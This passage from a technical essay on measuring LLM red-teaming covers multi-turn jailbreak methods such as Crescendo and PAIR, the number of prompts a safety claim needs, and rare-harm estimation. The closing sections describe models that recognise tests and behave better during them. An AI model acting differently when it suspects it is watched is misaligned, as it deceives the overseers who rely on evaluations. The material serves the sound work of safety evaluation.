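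Memory of failed turns can make a larger difference. With GPT-4o as the target, a single run of the method by Novikova and colleagues, limited to 20 calls, succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench goals. The best competing method, which was also conversational, reached 15.6% in five runs with up to 100 calls. The pattern was the same for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B. Extra attempts can't explain this lead, because the more successful method had fewer. But that method also received scores and explanations from the model that decided the final result, so some of its lead may come from learning which responses that model counts as successes.

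The component test by Zhang and colleagues gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They started with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with the corresponding part of another method, keeping the budget, targets and judges the same. Changing how the attack writes its messages made the most difference, and Crescendo's own way worked best. Changing how it rewrites failed messages, or how it decides whether to continue or go back, usually mattered less. The two methods that write each message after reading the last reply, Crescendo and X-Teaming, had the highest success rates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these two methods make better use of the target's replies, but they may also have better instructions, since each method uses its own.

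The rules for retrying do matter, however. When Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for rewriting them and steering the conversation, the hybrid beat both original methods on 19 of 21 targets. On several targets, its success rate was over 20 percentage points higher than Crescendo's.

### An experiment that would separate the three

A cleaner test would use the same goals, judge and number of calls to the target in each of four arms. With 60 calls per goal, for example, one arm could consist of 60 single prompts, and each of the other three could consist of ten six-turn conversations.

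| Arm | Conversation | Attacker reads this target's replies | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled single prompts | No | No | Jailbreak-R1 with 50 attempts, run by Feng and colleagues |
| Replayed conversations | Yes | No | MultiBreak, by Song and colleagues |
| Live conversations, replies hidden | Yes | No | SEMA, by Feng and colleagues |
| Fully adaptive conversations | Yes | Yes | SEMA-Auto, by Feng and colleagues |

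If only the number of tries matters, all four arms should reach about the same share of goals after 60 calls. If conversation weakens refusals, the arm with hidden replies should beat the single prompts. If learning from replies matters, the fully adaptive arm should beat the one with hidden replies. The replayed conversations would show whether messages that worked on one model need adjusting for another. If the replays did as well as the adaptive arm, testers could do without a live attacker.

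The same attacker model should write the messages in every arm except the replays, or the effect of better writing could be mistaken for an effect of conversation. The judge should score every reply in every arm. Otherwise the single prompts would get 60 chances to succeed and the conversations only ten. The recordings should include both failed and successful conversations, or the replay arm would benefit from a search not counted in its 60 calls.

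The design also can't show whether reading replies helps an attacker that starts a fresh chat for each message, because the only arm in which the attacker reads replies also uses conversations. A fifth arm could test this with a method such as PAIR, which rewrites a single prompt after each refusal.

Published studies have tested each of the four arms, but none of these studies tests all four with equal numbers of calls. The two SEMA papers come closest. They test single prompts, blind conversations and adaptive conversations on the same HarmBench goals, but the attackers were trained differently and use different numbers of calls. The full experiment would not be especially large, since 159 goals with 60 calls per goal in each of the four arms would take 38,160 calls for each target.

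## How many independent tests a safety claim needs

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 520 harmful prompts, the number in AdvBench, and gets no harmful reply. How well this *null result* supports a developer's claim depends on the claim: that harmful replies are rarer than some limit, that the test would have caught a model that fails too often, or that a new model is safer than an old one. Each claim needs a different number of prompts, and all of them need more as harmful replies get rarer.

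The *harm rate*, $p$, is the probability that one trial produces a harmful reply under a stated procedure and judge. The simplest calculations treat the trials as independent and the judge as perfect. In practice, judges make mistakes, and near-identical prompts in a suite don't give independent trials. The results also may not apply to everyday use.

### An upper bound on the harm rate

As with repeated attempts at one goal, the chance that all $n$ trials are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

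$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. At any higher rate, a test with no harmful responses would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.57% also depends on what we knew about the model before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

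There is a shortcut for small rates. The logarithm of $1-p$ is then close to $-p$, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so $np \approx 3$ and

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58%, almost the same as the exact formula.

If the test produces $k$ failures instead of none, the exact bound is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

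One failure in 520 prompts raises the upper bound of the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson interval* from 0.57% to 0.91%. The two-sided version, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, splits the 5% chance of error equally between the upper and lower bounds. Replacing 0.05 with 0.025 raises the upper bound for 520 prompts with no failures to 0.71%. Both bounds are correct, but testers should state which one they report.

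A bound for a whole suite can be much tighter than the bound for any one kind of harm. If a model passed all 12,000 prompts in AILuminate's official set, the bound on its average harm rate would be 0.025%. Each of the 12 hazards has only 1,000 prompts, so the bound for each would be 0.30%. The tester can get 95% confidence in all 12 bounds at once by dividing the 5% risk of error among them, which raises each bound to 0.55%.

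### The chance of missing a real fault

The same formula gives the probability that a faulty model passes. Kaur calls such a pass *false certification*. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 59% chance ($0.999^{520}$) of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. With the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, another public suite, the chance is 73%.

To keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, the tester needs

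$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)},$$

which is 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. AdvBench is therefore big enough to catch a model that fails 1% of the time, but would usually miss one that fails 0.1% of the time.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects many acceptable models. If the limit is a 1% failure rate and a model's true failure rate is 0.5%, the model has only a 22% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure. Allowing one failure raises that chance to 32%, but the test then needs 473 prompts to be equally strict with a model at the limit. Testers have to choose the number of permitted failures beforehand, because adding prompts after each failure until the result meets the limit gives a faulty model several chances to pass.

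### Telling two models apart

Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more prompts than catching a single bad one. Suppose the old model has a harm rate of $p_A = 1\%$ and the new one $p_B = 0.5\%$, and each gets its own sample of $n$ prompts. The observed difference between them varies by chance, with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

Testers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing an improvement when the models are equally safe. In a one-sided test, they announce one only if the observed difference is more than 1.6449 standard errors. The test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real improvement. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.8416 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.4865 in total. Setting $p_A-p_B = 2.4865\,\mathrm{SE}$ and solving for $n$ gives

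$$n=\frac{2.4865^2\,(0.0099+0.004975)}{0.005^2}\approx 3{,}679$$

prompts per model. A two-sided test, which also looks for a change for the worse, needs about 4,670. In simulations of the one-sided test by Kaur, AdvBench's 520 prompts had a power of only 22.6%, so a developer who halved the harm rate would usually have no statistically convincing result to show for it.

The two best models in Cisco's single-prompt test were Claude Opus 4.5, which failed on about 44 of 2,006 prompts, and GPT-5.4, which failed on about 55. If their true failure rates differed by that much, detecting the difference with 80% power would take nearly 10,000 prompts per model, using separate samples.

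Sending both models the same prompts can reduce the number. For each prompt, the tester subtracts one model's result from the other's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. If both models fail on a share $p_{AB}$ of the prompts, the variance of this difference is

$$\sigma_D^2=p_A+p_B-2p_{AB}-(p_A-p_B)^2,$$

and the required number is

$$n=\frac{2.4865^2\,\sigma_D^2}{(p_A-p_B)^2}.$$

The variance falls as the models share more failures. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an equivalent formula based on the correlation between the two models' results. The requirements for a fall from 1% to 0.5% are as follows.

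| Share of the new model's failures that the old model also has | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,704 |
| Half | 2,467 |
| All | 1,231 |

Pairing adds 25 prompts in the worst case and reduces the number needed by two-thirds in the best. The best-case figure is slightly optimistic because the models would differ on only about six prompts, too few for the normal approximation behind the formula. An exact test needs around 1,340 prompts.

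Kotawala found that pairing two models' results on the same questions reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. But that leaderboard measures capability, and models tend to get the same hard questions wrong. Failures on harmful prompts may overlap less, since few of the attacks that Jain and colleagues replayed worked on a second model.

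Kotawala also warns against taking the sample size for separate samples from a standard calculator and multiplying it by one minus the correlation. With three of the five formulas and tools compared, this gives about half the correct number, because their output covers the variance of only one model. In the worked example, this method gives 515 prompts when the test needs 1,028.

### How far a clean result should change our minds

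Kaur measures the strength of a null result with a *likelihood ratio*. Let $p_u$ be the harm rate of a model that we would consider unsafe and $p_s$ the rate of one that we would accept. The ratio compares how probable a clean result is under each:

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

To get the new odds that the model is unsafe, multiply the earlier odds by $\Lambda_0$. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts gives $\Lambda_0 = 0.073$. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should lower the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%.

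If exactly one of the 520 prompts produces harm, the ratio is

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{p_u}{p_s}\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n-1}.$$

The table shows how strongly each result favours one hypothesis over the other, with the acceptable rate set at half the unsafe rate.

| Unsafe rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times, towards acceptable | 6.8 times, towards acceptable |
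| 0.5% | 3.7 times, towards acceptable | 1.8 times, towards acceptable |
| 0.2% | 1.7 times, towards acceptable | 1.2 times, towards unsafe |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times, towards acceptable | 1.5 times, towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times, towards acceptable | 1.9 times, towards unsafe |

Kaur concludes that a clean suite is stronger evidence than one observed failure when harm is common, and weaker when harm is rare. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at an unsafe rate of about 0.13%. Her arithmetic is correct, but her conclusion is easy to misread because a single failure doesn't always count against the model. At an unsafe rate of 1%, an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure also suggests that the model is acceptable. A single failure counts against the model only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%,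 so a clean suite is stronger evidence than such a failure only between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

These ratios concern how often a model fails. An existence proof like GAO's still needs only one failure.

The number of clean prompts needed also depends heavily on the acceptable rate. With an unsafe rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, it takes 4,602 clean prompts to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of ten. If only a model that never fails is acceptable, 2,302 are enough, because the two hypotheses are then easier to tell apart.

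The highest acceptable odds that a model is unsafe depend on how bad releasing an unsafe model would be compared with delaying an acceptable one. If it would be 100 times as bad, release makes sense only if those odds are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes 915 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. It takes 9,204 if the failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

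Kaur, the sole author of this analysis, works at a company lab, APIsec Research Labs. The mathematics is simple enough for anyone to check, but she assumed the harm rates because few published estimates exist for frontier models. Her figures show what a suite could establish if harm occurred at a given rate, and they are not measurements of any model.

The next table compares the requirements. The first four rows apply to a test that produces no harmful replies, and the last two give the number of prompts each model must answer.

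| Claim | Harm rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of this rate, against half of it, fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| The same odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The same odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| The test has 80% power to detect a fall to half this rate, with separate prompts | 3,679 | 37,065 | 370,923 |
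| The same, with shared prompts and complete overlap of failures | 1,231 | 12,359 | 123,645 |

### Whether the cost must grow as 1/p

In every row, when harm is ten times rarer, the test must be about ten times larger. Kaur concludes that if a tester can run at most 100,000 prompts and the unsafe rate is below about one in 72,000, even a result with no failures can't halve the odds that the model has the unsafe rate rather than half that rate. For harms that rare, she argues, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. She adds that a method whose test size grew more slowly than $1/p$ would move this limit.

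Statisticians have long had such a method for other rare events. *Importance sampling* draws replies from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the alteration. For a given prompt $c$ and $k$ sampled replies $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the estimated harm rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $q$ is the altered copy's probability of giving the reply, $p_{\text{target}}$ is the target's, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the reply's *weight*. A reply that the copy gives too often gets a proportionally smaller weight, so the estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful reply that the target can.

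Suppose the shop's assistant leaks the discount code in one particular reply, which it gives once in 10,000 chats, and an altered copy gives that reply half the time. Among 100 replies from the copy, about 50 contain the code, and each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a leak. The estimate is $50 \times 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001$, which matches the true rate, with a typical error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need about a million replies for the same precision. If the leak were a hundred times rarer and the copy still produced it half the time, 100 replies would still be enough. The $1/p$ growth in the number of replies needed therefore comes from sampling the unaltered target, and a tester with a good enough copy can avoid it.

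Sampling from a poor copy can give a worse estimate than sampling from the assistant itself. Suppose the assistant also leaks the code in a different reply, which it gives three times in 10,000, but the copy gives that reply only once in 10,000. Testers who drew 100 samples from the copy would probably miss it and estimate a leak rate of 0.01% instead of 0.04%. If the reply did turn up, its weight would be 3 and the estimate would jump to over 3%. Testers can limit such jumps by drawing some samples from the assistant itself. If a tenth of the samples come from the assistant and the weights account for this, no weight can exceed 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this precaution to estimate error rates over varied inputs instead of one fixed prompt.

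### Savings on rare harmful replies

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful replies from five open models. They made the altered copy of each model by weakening the internal signal associated with refusal. To keep the importance weights stable, they blended each copy with its target model and could switch back to the target partway through a reply.

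When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of StrongREJECT's 313 plain requests harmfully. When it sampled its words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, the judge considered at least one reply harmful for 74% of the requests. Some of this rise may be false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if the model were harmless. Importance sampling doesn't correct this, because it estimates how often the judge would flag a reply, rightly or wrongly.

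Angell and colleagues used their altered copies to match the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies per prompt. The evidence is weaker for the rarest harms, because they compared their estimates with a plain sample of 10,000 replies. At a rate of one in 10,000, such a sample has a 37% chance of containing no harmful reply, and they left prompts where this happened out of the comparison. The paper also gives much smaller estimates, including one of five in a trillion, which can't be checked with 10,000 replies.

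*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples replies directly from the target, without an altered copy. The method starts many replies and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in harm, then continues more replies from the sparse groups and fewer from the crowded ones. Each reply carries a share of the total probability, and the method adjusts these shares so that the final estimate stays correct on average.

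The best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about once in 80,000 replies. When the method relied only on the judge's scores for unfinished text, it was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, presumably because it is hard to predict from the first few words of a story how it will end.

Liu and colleagues also reran the method by Angell and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B. For three kinds of harm, the rerun's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for Liu and colleagues' own method. But for two of the three, the altered copy gave harmful replies less often than the target did, so the rerun may only show how the method performs with a badly tuned copy. The true rates were also fairly high, between 0.25% and 3.8%. At a rate of 2.6%, the average of five plain samples of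 the same size would typically be off by about 9%, so neither method was needed there.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest reduction in computation. Its method trains the altered copy to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than plain sampling, even counting the training. On GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates for such an event typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, which is a wide margin but enough to distinguish one in ten million from one in ten thousand.

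This is good evidence that the number of tests needed does not have to grow as $1/p$, though it comes from easier conditions than a red team faces. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The 800-fold figure is for events in which particular words or word fragments appeared, which software can check without error. A harmful reply can take many forms, so a copy is more likely to miss some of them.

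### When guided sampling finds nothing

If plain sampling finds no harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of harm. Importance sampling that finds no harm gives no such bound, because the copy may have missed the harmful outputs. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, another guided method, Twisted SMC, estimated a rate of zero in all five runs for a kind of harm that occurred 0.25% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the same failure in very small models, where methods that search for inputs leading to a rare output often find none and estimate its probability as zero.

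Nazeri and colleagues use guided search for a more limited purpose that avoids this danger. Their program searches the possible replies to one prompt for harmful ones and adds up their exact probabilities. This total can't exceed the true harm rate, so it is a proven lower bound even if the search was poor. In one experiment on a small Llama model, the lower bound was about four in ten million, while plain sampling with the same computation found no harm and gave an upper bound of 5%, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two. More searching can show that a model is unsafe by raising the lower bound, but it can't show that the model is safe because it doesn't reduce the upper bound.

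### One prompt, one turn

The harm rates reported by Angell and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues apply to specific prompts, and even a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for close rewordings of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Qwen2.5 7B, the estimated harm rate rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording.

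One study used the spread of harm rates across a sample of prompts to estimate the risk from untested ones. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts have a harm rate of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $m$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^m$. Predictions from 30% of the study's 7,725 rewordings agreed well with results from the other 70%. But the split was random, so most of the "new" prompts were rewordings of requests already in the sample. Predicting the harm rate for an unfamiliar kind of request would be much harder.

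Outside testers usually can't use these methods on commercial chatbots. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals to make the altered copy, and any importance sampling requires the target's probability for each sampled reply. Testers can run Liu and colleagues' method without the internals, but they still have to pause and copy unfinished replies, and the estimates are usually less accurate.

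In a conversation, small mismatches between the copy and the target build up with every turn, because the conversation's weight is the product of the weights of its replies. The tester also needs a model of what the user would say next, which an automated attacker provides. The attacker's probabilities cancel out of the weight because it responds to the same conversation in the same way whichever model wrote the replies. Angell and colleagues give a formula for this case but tested only single turns. *SCARCE* (2026) instead tries to estimate the chance of a violation per turn across a whole population of users, a chosen fraction of whom are attackers.

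## How related prompts and adaptive campaigns count as evidence

The sample sizes in the previous section assume independent trials, in which one result doesn't help to predict the next once we know the model's harm rate. But red-team trials are often related. A chatbot that refuses one request will probably also refuse an exact repeat or a paraphrase, such as one of AdvBench's near-copies. Two attacks in one conversation are also related, because they share the chatbot's earlier replies. In each case, the second trial adds less information than an independent one would.

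### The design effect

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their usual correction is the *design effect*,

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of trials in a group. The *intra-cluster correlation*, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, $n_{\text{eff}} = n/\mathrm{DEFF}$, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information. If $\rho$ is 0, every trial counts in full. If $\rho$ is 1, all the results in a group are the same and only the number of groups matters.

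Cisco's multi-turn test contains 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks from 97 conversations for each model. Conley and Chang calculated their margins of error as if the attacks were independent. For Claude Opus 4.5, where 11.16% of attacks succeeded, this gives a 95% margin of about ±2.9 percentage points. There were about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so if the correlation $\rho$ between attacks in the same conversation were 0.5, the design effect would be $1 + 3.8 \times 0.5 = 2.9$. The 466 attacks would then give about as much information as 161 independent attacks, and the margin would be ±4.9 points. If the attacks in a conversation always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be ±6.3 points.

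This can change which differences between models look real. Claude Opus 4.6 had a multi-turn attack success rate of 16.20%, five points above Opus 4.5. With 466 independent attacks on each model, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two were equally safe. With $\rho = 0.5$ it would arise about one time in five, and even with $\rho = 0.1$ the probability exceeds the usual 5% threshold. Conley and Chang warn that their margins may be too narrow, but they attribute this to the approximation they used, not the grouping.

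### How closely related trials are in practice

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, since Conley and Chang don't report $\rho$. Other data suggest that it isn't extreme. In SABER, the forecasting method of Feng and colleagues, the beta distribution of success chances implies that two attempts at the same goal have a correlation of

$$\rho=\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

For the ADV-LLM attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the published parameters of 0.16 and 0.44 give $\rho \approx 0.63$. At that correlation, a hundred attempts at each of 159 goals (15,900 in total) estimate the average success rate only about as precisely as 250 independent attempts would. For text augmentation, $\rho$ is about 0.28, and the same number of attempts is equivalent to about 540 independent ones.

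More attempts at the same goals would barely make the average more precise, because the effective sample size per goal cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 1.6 for ADV-LLM. Adding goals would help more. Repeated attempts are still needed to estimate a best-of-$N$ rate.

Benchmarks outside safety show similar or stronger correlations:

- Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed Anthropic models' results on MGSM, which repeats each maths question in several languages. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.28.
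- *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs on a coding benchmark.
- In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times. The ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, so asking a judge model the same question ten times may be barely better than asking once.
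- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions per underlying rule and a $\rho$ of about 0.9. Allowing for this widened the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

Testers with the raw results don't have to guess $\rho$. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the effect of grouping directly. For each group $c$, the tester subtracts the overall average from every result and adds up the differences, which gives a total $D_c$. With $n$ trials in all, the standard error is then approximately

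$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

If results in the same group tend to agree, their differences from the average add up instead of cancelling out, so the group totals and the standard error grow. The method needs many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Cisco's 97 conversations per model would be enough. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the groups.

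### Clean results from related prompts

When a test finds no harmful replies, every result equals the average, so the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero. The data then contain no information about $\rho$, and the tester has to take its value from other tests.

Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model here, because dividing $n$ by the design effect is only an approximation. For a harm rate $p$, set $\alpha = p(1-\rho)/\rho$ and $\beta = (1-p)(1-\rho)/\rho$. The chance that all $g$ groups of $m$ prompts come back clean is

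$$\left[\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+m)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\right]^{g}.$$

Suppose a suite has 520 prompts in 52 families of ten paraphrases, and the model gives harmful replies 1% of the time.

| Correlation within a family | Chance that the model passes all 520 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 59% |

A suite the size of AdvBench would almost certainly expose a failure in this model if its prompts were independent, but at a correlation of 0.5 it would find none more than one time in five. The shortcut correctly shows that correlation makes a clean result more likely, but it gets the size of the increase wrong. At a correlation of 0.1, it treats the suite as 274 independent prompts and puts the chance of a clean result at 6.4%, more than double the beta-binomial figure.

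### Four flagged prompts in 328

Kaur gives an older example of how unclear counts can hide this problem. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that, in four cases out of 328 harmful prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counting prompts, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

But Anthropic had sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all. A claim about everyday use would need the rate per reply, since users receive replies, and the card didn't give the number of harmful ones. If a prompt counted as a case when at least one of its five replies was worse than the refusal, between four and 20 replies were worse, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The card does mention that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of the sampled replies, as would be expected if replies to the same prompt are correlated. Treating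 all 1,640 as independent would make the result seem more precise than it was.

### A campaign is one trial

The messages in an adaptive attack are even harder to count, because each one depends on the last reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages this way has run one trial. The design effect can't correct a count of a hundred, because it applies only when the trials in a group are alike, and an attacker's opening question and final request have quite different chances of success.

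Suppose ten campaigns of 100 messages each produce nothing harmful. A tester who counts 1,000 trials would report an upper bound of 0.3% on the harm rate, but that figure has no clear meaning because it describes neither a typical message nor a typical campaign. The correct count is ten trials, one per campaign, which gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance that a campaign succeeds.

A true repetition of a campaign needs a different operator or random seed, and nothing can carry over from earlier campaigns, including notes, training updates and messages that worked. The target must also start fresh, so the tester can't use an account whose chat memory contains the last campaign.

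Repeating a campaign with new seeds shows how much luck affects one attacker's results, while using different people or programs is more likely to reveal weaknesses that attacker misses. Suppose an attacker program reliably finds the weakness in nine out of ten unsafe models but never finds it in the tenth. If every campaign had an independent 90% chance of success, five campaigns would all miss an unsafe model's weakness only once in 100,000 times. With this program, all five miss it one time in ten, and trying more seeds doesn't lower that rate.

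Chance alone can affect results a good deal. *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies randomness in attacks such as Crescendo and PAIR. It reports that Fraser and colleagues had already found that trivial changes in procedure altered safety scores, and that measuring the variation takes several runs.

Separate campaigns on the same goal are also related if the claim covers other goals. Jain and colleagues ran 315 contests against each model, but on only 21 scenarios. Those contests provide a lot of evidence about the 21 scenarios, but less about the success rate on new ones. For predicting that rate, with 15 contests per scenario and a $\rho$ of 0.5, they would provide about as much evidence as 39 independent contests.

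### Why a high success rate does not make a good test

We learn little from an attacker that usually succeeds if it would also succeed against a model we consider acceptable. Kaur expresses this using $q_1$, the chance that a campaign finds harm in an unsafe model, and $q_0$, the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. The second probability may be above zero because an acceptable model may still fail occasionally, and a judge may raise a false alarm.

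After a failed campaign, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in *bits*,

$$\kappa=\left|\log_2\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|,$$

where one bit changes the odds by a factor of two. After a successful campaign, the factor is $q_1/q_0$. The table shows three imaginary attackers, starting from a 50% chance that the model is unsafe.

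| $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Evidence from a failed campaign | Chance of unsafe after a failed campaign | Chance of unsafe after a successful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 bits | 40% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.50 bits | 41% | 97% |

The first two attackers beat unsafe models equally often, but one failed campaign by the first is stronger evidence than five by the second, which together provide 2.92 bits. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ were equal, neither a success nor a failure would provide any evidence. The attacker in the last row rarely succeeds, so its failures are weak evidence, but a success would leave almost no doubt that the model is unsafe.

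A campaign that distinguishes well between unsafe and acceptable models can also replace many fixed prompts. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, a suite with no failures needs about 4,400 independent prompts to provide 3.17 bits of evidence. The comparison depends on $q_1$ and $q_0$, which Kaur made up to illustrate the calculation. She reports no published attack for which anyone has measured both.

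The calculation also records only whether each campaign succeeded. If an attacker eventually succeeds against every model, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both near 1, but the attacker may need two turns for an unsafe model and 40 for an acceptable one. Recording the number of turns in each campaign would recover some of the lost information.

### Measuring the two probabilities

To estimate $q_1$, testers need a *positive control*, a model that they know has the fault. The shop could build a copy of its assistant that gives away the discount code under a particular kind of pressure, then run 20 fresh campaigns against it. Eighteen successes would suggest a $q_1$ of 0.9, but with so few campaigns the 95% lower bound is only 0.72. If $q_1$ were 0.72 and $q_0$ were 0.1, a failed campaign against the real assistant would provide 1.7 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

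The control must also be about as hard to break as the faulty models the test is meant to catch. Nearly any attacker would succeed against a copy with no safety training, so such a control could give a $q_1$ close to 1 even if the attacker missed every subtle weakness. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none publish how often their test procedures succeed against them.

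Testers can use the same idea to check one part of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a monitor to look for models cheating during evaluations. To estimate how many cases the monitor missed, AISI ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, since real cases may differ from the known ones.

Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. A model that has passed every earlier test may still have an undiscovered fault. If a new campaign succeeds against it, we can't tell whether the campaign has a high $q_0$ or the model was never acceptable. A model that refuses everything is certainly safe, but running campaigns against it measures only the judge's false alarms. This provides a lower bound on $q_0$, but a cautious tester needs an upper bound.

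With a maximum for $q_0$, the tester can calculate the minimum evidence a failed campaign provides. For instance, if $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is at most 0.5, a failed campaign provides at least 2.3 bits.

### Models that suspect a test

A positive control also assumes that the real target behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Test awareness is a particular problem for red teaming because a model that detects a test might behave better than usual.

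Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the audit results for the effect.

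Searching transcripts for remarks about tests isn't enough to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

Suppose an unsafe model recognises half of all campaigns as tests and behaves perfectly in those. An attacker with a $q_1$ of 0.9 on the positive control would have a $q_1$ of only 0.45 on this model. With a $q_0$ of 0.1, a failed campaign would then provide 0.71 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. Repetition helps if the model recognises a random half each time, but if it always recognises the same set-up, further campaigns with that set-up add nothing. Kaur similarly argues, without claiming a proof, that when a model adopts one strategy for everything it takes to be a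 test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

### Risk that builds up over turns

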